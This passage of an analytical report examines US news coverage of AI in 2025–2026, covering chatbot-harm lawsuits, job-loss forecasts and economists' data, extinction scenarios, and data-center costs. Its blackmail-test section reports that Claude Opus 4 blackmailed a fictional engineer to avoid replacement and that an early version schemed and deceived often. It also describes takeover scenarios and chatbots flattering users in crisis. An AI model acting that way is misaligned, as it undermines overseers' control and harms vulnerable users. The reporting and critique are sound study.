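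*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* would probably count the headline as positive. Allaham and colleagues would count the article as reporting a socioeconomic or environmental harm. Vicsek and colleagues would classify it as emphasizing benefits but mentioning some costs, and Piper and Pearman's models might assign it the moral "prudence", which counts as caution. All four results would be correct, but together they would look like a disagreement about whether the news is biased.

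The choice of outlets matters about as much. Business outlets write a lot about products and profits, so they may look more favorable than general newspapers. A study that includes more of them will probably find more favorable coverage. The Wall Street Journal alone tipped Vicsek and colleagues' result toward benefits.

Their study and Piper and Pearman's are the easiest to compare because both used full articles from the same three US newspapers, though Piper and Pearman also included a Canadian one. The earlier articles emphasized benefits more often than costs (46% vs. 37%), while the later ones were negative more often than positive (33% vs. about 25%). Coverage may have become more critical after ChatGPT came out, but one team used human coders and the other used language models, which could explain some or all of the difference.

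None of these studies found coverage as negative as public opinion. In Pew's 2025 survey, adults who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by five to one. In the North American newspapers, negative articles outnumbered positive ones by about four to three. The average tone of the news doesn't seem enough to explain the public's worries. People may remember bad news better than good, or their worries may come from somewhere other than the news.

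### How much of this describes 2025

| Study | Period covered | Material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021–June 2022 | Three US newspapers |
| University of Manchester | June 2020–September 2023 | One US and two foreign newspapers |
| Barakat | January–March 2024 | The New York Times |
| Piper and Pearman | January 2022–September 2024 | Twelve outlets in four regions |
| Allaham and colleagues | January 2022–October 2024 | Freely available sites in six countries |
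| Anthis and colleagues | 2018–2024 | Newspapers, Twitter and interviews |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | August 2024–July 2025 | Headlines |

All but one of these datasets end before 2025, and the exception ends in July 2025, before the Raine family sued OpenAI. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis on 300 articles from the same three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues used, covers articles only through 2024. Its eight main frames include work and automation, environmental impact, and whether the AI boom is a bubble, so these subjects were already established in the elite press when 2025 began.

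Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) covers all of 2025, with 12,000 articles from 500 outlets in 37 countries and other markets. Carma, a commercial media-monitoring firm, mostly measured who received attention. OpenAI accounted for 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic for 4%. Among AI leaders, OpenAI's Sam Altman received 33% of the attention, Elon Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%, even though Amodei gave his warning about white-collar jobs that year. The results aren't specific to the United States, and no study of similar size seems to have measured the tone of US coverage over the whole year.

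The Irish Times' *Can we just have one day when no one mentions AI* (2025) counted more than 2,100 headlines worldwide that mentioned AI on the first Monday of August 2025, up from 764 on the same Monday a year earlier. In 2015 there were nine, including two about the artist Ai Weiwei. A single day's count is a rough measure, but an increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* found that coverage peaked in October 2024 and January 2025, then declined toward the middle of 2025. This decline is compatible with a year-over-year increase, since there could still have been much more coverage in summer 2025 than in summer 2024.

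### Television, podcasts and local news

Nearly all of these studies use written articles, mostly from national outlets. Many Americans get their news from television instead, and researchers don't seem to have systematically studied how US television covered AI in 2025. Such a study could use a public tool, described by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, that can search transcripts of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC going back to 2010.

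The television evidence so far comes mainly from Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that often criticizes Fox. Media Matters' *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat* reports that in 2025 and early 2026 Fox Business sometimes attributed the opposition to local concerns such as water use and electricity demand, but later began to present opponents as a threat to American competitiveness. Berger, in *Fox personalities blame “far-left activists” and China for driving data center opposition*, describes Fox News and Fox Business hosts who blamed the political left for the opposition. These examples do not show how much of the networks' AI coverage such segments made up.

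Media Matters' *How broadcast TV news covered environmental justice in 2025* mentions a May segment on NBC Nightly News about pollution from AI infrastructure in Black communities and says reporting from this angle was nearly absent from broadcast news that year.

Researchers have studied podcasts even less. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments about extinction, jobs and human relationships that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about what AI would cause, and seldom about what was morally important. The study covers one program and doesn't measure how common each view was, so it can't show whether listeners heard more reassurance or more alarm.

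The available numbers on local news come from INK, a public relations agency with technology and energy clients. One INK analysis found that media mentions of data centers had risen 115% in a year and that roughly 80% to 90% of the coverage was neutral or positive. INK (2026) then found that local coverage rose 186% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while the tone became more skeptical. INK sells help with bad publicity, so it has a reason to emphasize such a change. Still, Berger's *Local news coverage shows Trump's pledge to electricity ratepayers* also cites local reports of opposition in both Republican and Democratic states, and that opposition was about more than electricity prices.

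Some communities have few local reporters to cover a data center. Columbia Journalism Review quotes a source in New Mexico who is convinced that some large companies deliberately look for such places. When a data center opens without a local newspaper nearby, residents' complaints are less likely to become news, and content analyses miss the complaints that go unreported.

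## News reports of chatbots harming their users

In Allaham and colleagues' collection of articles, which ends in October 2024, US outlets covered the category of harm that includes emotional dependence on chatbots less than any other. That month, a Florida mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her son's suicide. Over the next year, reporters covered her case and then a series of similar ones, most of which also reached the news through lawsuits.

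### The Character.AI lawsuit

Character.AI is an app where people talk with chatbots that play characters, most of them created by other users. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using it at 14 and grew attached to a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Garcia alleged the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and that the app did not respond adequately when her son wrote about harming himself. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed the technology and rehired both men.

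Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently thrown out claims against media companies over harmful speech, even when the plaintiffs blamed that speech for a child's suicide.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would be enough to win, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage". She also ruled that the app counted as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A missing age check, for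 example, would be a defect.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman calls the distinction between defects and expression illusory. He argues that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does, and that designing an app is itself a form of expression. He also predicted that plaintiffs' lawyers would see the ruling as encouragement to bring more cases. They did bring more, though they might have done so without the ruling.

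In January 2026, before any jury heard Garcia's case, Character.AI, its founders and Google settled it and four other suits by families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not immediately disclose the terms. Because of the settlement, no appeals court would review Conway's ruling. Character.AI had already announced in the fall of 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

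Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré (2026), *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and attributed its failure to high development costs. The lawsuits may have contributed, but the bankruptcy is poor evidence that they ruined the company. On November 4, the court approved rules for bidding on its assets, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

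### Reports of "AI psychosis"

In 2025 journalists also began to describe adults who became delusional during long conversations with chatbots. They called this "AI psychosis", which is not a medical diagnosis. The New York Times reported in August on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT and became convinced he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula. Other users came to believe the chatbot was conscious.

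*Psychiatrists Warn That Talking to AI Is Leading to Severe Mental Health Issues*, by Al-Sibai, covered an early attempt to collect reports of chatbots harming their users. Allen Frances, a psychiatry professor at Duke, and Luciana Ramos, a cognitive science student at Johns Hopkins, searched academic databases and news articles from November 2024 to July 2025. They linked 27 chatbots to ten kinds of harm, including delusions, self-harm and suicide.

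Frances and Ramos did not count cases, so their numbers measure the variety of products and harms, not how many people were harmed. Some of their evidence came from tests rather than patients. In one, a psychiatrist posed as a 14-year-old girl in crisis, and several chatbots urged suicide. The test showed that the products could respond dangerously, but nobody was hurt.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

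On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta rulebook for its chatbots allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages allowing this were errors that contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a version with parental controls.

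The evidence in this story was unusually good. In a suicide case, a family has to show that a chatbot's replies contributed to a death that might have happened anyway. Reuters had to show only that the rules existed, and Meta confirmed that they did. The document did not show how many children had such conversations or how the conversations affected them.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the chatbot's replies had validated his suicidal thoughts and that the company could have foreseen this. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that, like Garcia, they described the chatbot as a consumer product rather than a service.

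OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and in September it introduced parental controls. In court that November, it denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had misused the product in violation of its terms, that he had thought about suicide before he began using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two accounts are compatible, because months of conversation can include many referrals to a helpline as well as replies that make things worse.

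Seven more suits followed on November 6, four from relatives of people who had died and three from people who said ChatGPT had damaged their mental health, including Brooks. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, blame the version of ChatGPT that ran on the GPT-4o model, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people toward real-world support.

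The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for a single judge to handle all of these cases. In their petition, filed with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they blame much the same design features in every case, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with the user) and constant availability. Two law firms, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, brought all seven suits and had also represented Garcia. The similarities between the complaints are therefore weaker evidence than if unconnected lawyers had noticed the same pattern.

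In February 2026, the court combined the seven suits with the Raines' and four others. OpenAI supported the move, and Adam's father opposed it. By December, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

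State governments had also sued by then, Florida in June 2026 and eight other states on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. This accusation may be easier to prove than the families' claims, because a state can show that a company misled customers without showing that a chatbot caused a particular death.

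### What the coverage contained

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases of psychiatric harm linked to chatbots. The researchers found the articles by searching Google News and screening the first 100 results for each query. The articles appeared between September 16, 2025, and January 19, 2026, and 48 of them came from US outlets. Two people coded each article.

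| What the article contained | Articles | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A death by suicide as the outcome | 35 of 61 | 57.4% |
| A psychiatric hospitalization as the outcome | 12 of 61 | 19.7% |
| Harm attributed mainly to the AI system's behavior | 45 of 61 | 73.8% |
| Harm attributed mainly to the company or its design choices | 8 of 61 | 13.1% |
| Chat logs or screenshots as the evidence | 34 of 61 | 55.7% |
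| Police or medical records as the evidence | 1 of 61 | 1.6% |
| A lawsuit | 42 of 45 | 93.3% |
| A call for regulation | 51 of 60 | 85% |

The totals differ because the coders left some entries blank. If none of the articles with a blank entry mentioned a lawsuit or a call for regulation, the last two shares would fall to 59% and 72%.

All of these percentages are shares of articles, although the paper's abstract describes some of them as shares of cases. The data include only 36 cases, so a total of 61 can't refer to cases. In shares of articles, a case that gets a lot of coverage counts many times. For example, if seven newspapers report the same suicide and three others each report a different hospitalization, suicide is the outcome in 70% of the articles but only 25% of the cases.

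The percentages are even less reliable as a guide to chatbot users in general. Nineteen of the 21 articles about minors described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults aged 18 to 64. This difference doesn't show that chatbots are more dangerous for children. A teenager who recovers from a crisis may never appear in the news, partly because reporters and families have good reasons to protect the child's privacy.

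Chung and colleagues also used search queries such as "ChatGPT suicide" and "character AI suicide", so it isn't surprising that suicide was the most common outcome. Those terms would have made it harder to find people who used chatbots so much that they lost sleep or dropped their friends.

The articles almost never used police or medical records, which is a weakness in the coverage but does not make the stories baseless. Chat logs are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote but much weaker evidence of why someone died, especially when readers see only the excerpts that a plaintiff's lawyer chose for a complaint. Four of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation for the harm. Reporters chose their verbs more carefully, with 33 articles using "alleged" for the link between the chatbot and the harm and only five using "caused".

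Only 18 articles included crisis resources. A later KQED story, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), opens with the number of the US suicide lifeline, 988, which takes calls and texts.

### Who gets the blame

A story about a death linked to a chatbot can blame several different parties, and each version points to a different remedy.

| Who or what gets the blame | What went wrong | Remedy it suggests |
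| --- | --- | --- |
| A defective product | The design made harmful conversations likely | Compensation and a redesign |
| A negligent company | Executives knew of the risk or should have | Safety testing, penalties |
| A vulnerable user | An existing illness or crisis led to the harm | Better mental health care |
| Absent parents | Nobody supervised the child | Parental controls, advice for families |
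| The chatbot as an agent | The chatbot manipulated its user | Restrictions on the chatbot, with no obvious person to hold responsible |

Under strict product liability, a family has to prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, as it would in a negligence claim. This is why OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), so the families may have trouble persuading a judge that ChatGPT is a product.

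Conway's distinction between design and expression will be hard to apply, as sycophancy shows. If a chatbot agrees with a user who says that life is pointless, a court could reasonably call the agreement expression, because it is part of the conversation, or design, because the company's training made the chatbot likely to agree.

JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) also quotes a policy argument against strict liability from the law professor John McGinnis, who thinks it would discourage companies from releasing AI systems that do more good than harm. He argues that courts see the people a product hurt but can't easily see those it helped. A supporter of strict liability could answer that a product with large benefits should earn enough to compensate the few people it injures. That answer is less convincing for free products, whose users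 may benefit a lot without paying anything.

The families usually blame both the product and the company. In Senate testimony in September, Garcia (2025) criticized design choices, including a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The Meta story best fits the view that the company was negligent, because employees had written the rules down.

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed the user, at least in part. Plaintiffs anticipate this defense. When Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, it described him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems. Of the articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed, 12 reported a history of mental illness, 8 reported that the person had none, and 38 didn't mention it or left it unclear. Readers of those 38 articles therefore couldn't judge how much mental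 illness or the chatbot had contributed to the harm.

A company may still be to blame when a user was already ill. If it knows that many of its customers are lonely or depressed, it has more reason to design for them. But an earlier illness makes it harder to prove that a death would not have happened without the chatbot.

These stories usually portray parents as unaware of what was happening. Garcia said in an interview quoted by LegalReader that she did not know a child could have sexual conversations with a chatbot. Her claim that Character.AI failed to warn her depended on this, since she alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger. Mathias Habib's father told reporters that his family had felt he was "totally safe".

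Chung and colleagues classified the main cause of harm as the system's behavior, the company, a failure of regulation or of the platform, or "mixed or unclear". They had no category for the user or the parents. An article that mainly blamed a teenager's depression would have had to go under "mixed or unclear", which held only six articles, so such stories were probably rare.

The 73.8% for the system's behavior is harder to interpret. Some of these articles may have treated the chatbot as an agent with intentions. Sentences like "ChatGPT convinced him" encourage that reading and can omit the company's role. But people can blame a product's behavior and still hold its maker responsible, as when they say a car's brakes failed and sue the manufacturer. Since most of the articles with an entry for legal action mentioned a lawsuit, many readers probably understood that the defendant was a company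 rather than a chatbot. Conway noted in passing that Character.AI's chatbot "is not a 'person'" with constitutional rights, a remark Goldman considered irrelevant because nobody had claimed that it was.

### Rare harm or early warning

The coverage may have exaggerated a rare harm. The review found 36 cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, including 67.7 million in the United States. Duffy cites a Pew survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they used chatbots every day. A product this popular will have many users who die by suicide even if it has no effect on them.

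A rough calculation shows how many. The US suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's American users died by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, the expected number would be

67,700,000 × 14 / 100,000 ≈ 9,500 deaths a year

Some of those people would have written to ChatGPT about their despair because it was available. Lawyers and reporters could find dozens of disturbing chat logs among 9,500 deaths even if ChatGPT had caused none of the deaths.

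The same calculation shows why a small number of reported cases isn't reassuring. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, about 95 more Americans would die each year. That is more than twice the number of cases in the review, but far too few to notice in national statistics. A 1% reduction would be just as hard to notice, and it would produce even fewer news stories, because people who feel better after talking with a chatbot rarely file lawsuits for reporters to cover. Chung and colleagues describe severe outcomes as apparently rare, but they can't establish this from their data because they don't know how many cases went unreported.

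People who take the reports seriously reply that doctors often learn about new dangers from individual cases. In 1961, doctors who noticed severe limb defects in a few babies helped show that the sedative thalidomide caused them. But case reports can also mislead. In 1998, a study of 12 children started a false alarm about vaccines and autism, and the journalist Brian Deer later found that its lead author had manipulated the data.

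Thalidomide's harm was easier to detect because the birth defects it caused were otherwise extremely rare, so a few cases among mothers who took the drug were strong evidence. Suicide and psychosis are much more common, and people with psychosis had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed. A few dozen cases of either among chatbot users are therefore weaker evidence that chatbots were the cause.

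The chat logs partly make up for this. A chat log can show a chatbot agreeing with a delusion line by line, whereas a doctor with a thalidomide case knew only that the mother had taken the drug. Researchers' tests also support the idea that such failures happen. The Associated Press's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries* (2025) covered one such test, and Chung and colleagues cite another in which leading models often responded badly to suicidal messages. So there is good evidence that chatbots sometimes give dangerous replies to people in crisis. Whether those replies caused particular deaths is much less certain, and neither the news reports nor the tests can show how often it happens.

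Chung and colleagues cite a review of clinical trials in which mental health chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term. But the trials did not systematically record harms, and they were supervised, unlike the chatbot use in the news reports.

The most useful numbers so far come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 700 million users, that would be about a million and half a million people, respectively. These figures measure how many people in trouble use ChatGPT, not how many it harmed, and talking to it may have helped some of them. But they show that even a small effect, good or bad, would involve a lot of people. Researchers could begin to measure that effect if OpenAI let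 them track what happened to these users after they talked to different versions of ChatGPT.

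## News reports of job losses, data centers and loss of human control

Families and their lawyers supplied most of the stories about chatbots harming users, which AI companies disputed. In the best-known story of 2025 about AI and jobs, the head of an AI company warned of job losses, and other executives disagreed with him.

### A warning about entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gives no study or calculation to support these numbers. It lists recent job cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike, but quotes only CrowdStrike citing AI as a reason. It also mentions contrary evidence from Anthropic's research, which found that people were using AI models mainly to help with their work, not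 to do it for them.

The headline called the forecast "a white-collar bloodbath". None of the article's quotations from Amodei include the word "bloodbath", but it became associated with him, as in the title of Lichtenberg's *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026).

Amodei wanted companies and the government to warn workers, and suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models. He did not propose slowing AI down, and told Axios, "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it." Like the newspapers in the University of Manchester study, he treated AI's arrival as inevitable.

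Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use, said in June that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, Fortune reported. In July he told Axios that AI would create far more and better jobs. By May 2026 he was calling forecasts like Amodei's "ridiculous" and blaming them on chief executives with a "God complex", according to Fortune.

Fortune quoted the investor Mark Cuban's reply that the country once had more than 2 million secretaries, and that new companies would again create more jobs than AI destroyed. The example shows that an economy can absorb the loss of a large occupation. But Cuban didn't address Amodei's main point about speed, because secretarial work declined over decades.

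### What economists found

Several groups of economists have since looked for the effect in employment data. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* describes a study by the Budget Lab at Yale. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and updated their results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland published Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026). Fairlie and Wu used a monthly government survey in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026). In the table, an occupation is "exposed" if AI could do or speed up a large share of its tasks.

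| Study | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brookings | Mix of occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release | Broad stability, with no growing share of exposed workers among the unemployed |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll employment to June 2026 | Employment of exposed workers aged 22 to 25 about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed workers of that age |
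| Kaymak | Unemployment since late 2022 | A larger rise in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because finding a new job took longer |
| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment of graduates aged 22 to 25 in summer 2026 | No significant rise compared with earlier summers |

The 19% figure is easy to misread as the share of jobs lost. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment of young workers in the less exposed ones grew by about 10%. The gap is

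1 − (0.89 / 1.10) ≈ 0.19

so only about half of it consists of jobs that disappeared. The rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it began before AI was widely used. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

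The Yale result is compatible with the payroll data. Workers in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of the labor force, and the Yale researchers said their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one. Fairlie and Wu's result is harder to reconcile with the payroll data, perhaps partly because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café counts as employed. A separate Brookings review judged the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

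Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found less damage to employment than the company's chief executive had predicted. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that McCrory saw no material rise in unemployment from AI by July 2026. McCrory found no relative increase in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate, whereas Kaymak found a relative increase among workers whose tasks AI is capable of doing. The different definitions of exposure may explain the different results. McCrory agreed that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had weakened.

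Amodei's public position moved back and forth over the same months. In May 2026 he said that when AI automates 90% of a job, people can expand the remaining 10% and become much more productive. In June he said that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

Larger numbers appeared in the news late in 2026. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report researchers' estimate that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The actual fall since April 2023 was about 700,000 jobs. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cites a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023. An employer's stated reason for layoffs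 is weak evidence, because blaming AI sounds better than admitting to poor sales or overhiring.

Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 because people left the labor force, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). In a labor force of about 170 million, reaching even 10% would take roughly 10 million more unemployed people. The five years in Amodei's forecast end in May 2030, so it could still come true, and companies were using AI much more by late 2026 than when he made it. The evidence so far supports his forecast of who would be hurt first, and possibly his explanation of why, but not his forecast of how many people would be hurt.

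The damage has also been hard to report because the payroll data and Kaymak both point to slower hiring rather than more firing. A layoff gives reporters a date, a number and people to interview, but someone who never got a job may not know that software was the reason.

### Forecasts of extinction

Most of 2025's best-known warnings about losing control of AI came from people outside the AI companies. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research. During 2027, the agents come to do nearly all of that research, and the staff can no longer tell what goals the agents are pursuing. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and the AI systems kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and people stay in control, though only a few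 of them hold the power.

In their September book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute made an argument that doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives. They argued that developers can't choose exactly which goals an AI system ends up with, because they train it instead of writing it line by line. A system far more capable than people would achieve its own goals, and people would die as a side effect because it would use the resources they need for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on building such systems.

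Critics doubt that this chain of steps is as certain as the title suggests. They argue that progress may be gradual, so developers could discover bad goals in weaker systems and learn to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that good behavior in a weak system proves little, since it may behave well only because it can't get away with anything else. They also think developers would have no second chance if a stronger system behaved differently. Neither side could settle this with the systems that existed in 2025.

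The Future of Life Institute's October statement was much shorter and contained no forecast. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, as well as Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and the Trump ally Steve Bannon. Transformer's headline began with Meghan and Bannon, which showed that the worry crosses political lines but didn't explain the reasons for it.

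Forecasts of human extinction are hard to check, but some of the earlier steps in *AI 2027* can be compared with events. Brookings wrote that the stable labor market looked more like the rival thesis of "AI as normal technology", which expects AI to spread slowly, as computers did. That was an early test, because *AI 2027* puts most of the upheaval after 2026. For late 2026 it predicts only turmoil in the market for junior programmers. This is fairly close to the payroll findings, which the Stanford research institute SIEPR notes showed young software developers among those hit hardest. But a weak job market for junior programmers could happen without any of the scenario's later, more important events.

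### The blackmail test

Anthropic itself was the source of a vivid 2025 story about an AI system resisting its makers. On May 22, it released Claude Opus 4 with a long safety report that described a staged test. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and they designed the scenario so that it could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

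In runs where the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, the model attempted blackmail 84% of the time. Anthropic said the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision makers, when it had the option. The company concluded that the model's concerning behavior did not pose a major new risk.

The headline of Shibu's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (2025) presented the test result as a prediction about readers. The 84% figure shows how often the model resorted to blackmail in the test scenario, but not how often such a situation would arise in ordinary use. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* also left the test out of its headline, though the article explained that the company was fictional and that the model had only two options. Fortune used the words "fictional test" in its summary and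 a month later called the test "a highly engineered experiment".

The headline of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) was more defensible, because a staged test can show an ability. But when Axios mentioned the test five days later in its article on jobs, it did not say that the company and the engineer were invented, so a reader could easily have thought the test involved a real Anthropic employee's secret.

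The same report included a less dramatic but arguably more worrying finding. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic attributed most of this to the model's tendency to obey harmful instructions, a flaw the company later largely fixed. It believed the final model behaved about as well as others on the market, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on that version.

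People who took the blackmail result seriously could point out that companies were giving AI systems access to real email. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note that models from across the industry sometimes took similar actions in fictional dilemmas, so the problem wasn't peculiar to Claude. In May 2026, Anthropic traced the behavior to science fiction in the model's training text, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). That makes a hidden wish to survive a less likely cause. It is only partly reassuring, because a system that imitates a fictional villain can still do damage if it has a real email account. The later research supports the claim that leading models of 2025 could, under pressure, act against the people they worked for, but it doesn't show that customers should expect blackmail.

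### Candor or marketing

Many critics think AI companies gain from frightening stories about AI. Employers can read a warning that software could replace half of junior office workers as an estimate of how much they might save on salaries, and investors can read it as an estimate of how large the market could be. Axios noted that Amodei gave his warning after a day on stage promoting Claude. Alarm can also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Huang accused Amodei of thinking that only Anthropic should build such dangerous technology, and Anthropic denied ever having claimed this.

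Amodei acknowledged to Axios that critics say "You're just hyping it up", and said they should ask themselves what would happen if the warnings were right. He also said that his proposed tax was not in his economic interest. This is weak evidence that he was sincere, because the proposal would cost him money only if Congress passed it.

The blackmail test is better evidence of candor. The result would not reassure a business deciding whether to let Claude read its email, since the model used a fictional employee's affair against him. McCrory's essay is harder to interpret. Publishing results that conflict with the chief executive's warning suggests that Anthropic was not simply promoting fear, but reassurance can also serve a company, for example by weakening the case for a tax.

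Marketing can't explain why Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down the industry's main project, since they had a book to sell and a nonprofit to fund but no AI model. It better fits the companies' choice of which statements to support. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. None of them signed the October 2025 call for a prohibition, which would have stopped work they were paying for. A critic would say that they support warnings only when the warnings don't restrict their business. An executive could answer that a ban would hold back careful companies and leave the field to reckless ones.

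Amodei may well have believed his warning and also known that it was good for business. His motives are weak evidence of whether he was right. Huang has the opposite incentive, since public alarm could lead to limits on the projects that buy Nvidia's chips, but that doesn't make his reassurance false. If the companies hoped that alarm would make the public enthusiastic, the polls suggest that it didn't.

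### Data centers and electricity bills

In January 2025, news reports on data centers were mostly technology and business stories about the $500 billion Stargate plan and competition with China. By the fall, many reporters were covering data centers as a local story about who pays for the power. Customers could see the cost of electricity on their own bills, so they did not need the industry to warn them about it. Residents, consumer advocates and candidates for office supplied much of the material for these local stories.

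Their best evidence came from PJM, which runs the electric grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. When it expects demand to grow faster than supply, the price rises, and utilities pass the cost on to customers, including those who live nowhere near a data center. The price for the year beginning in June 2025 was about $270 per megawatt per day, up from about $29 the year before. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion, or 63% of the total cost, to existing and expected data centers. These payments are only one part of a customer's bill, and bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17% to 20% that June.

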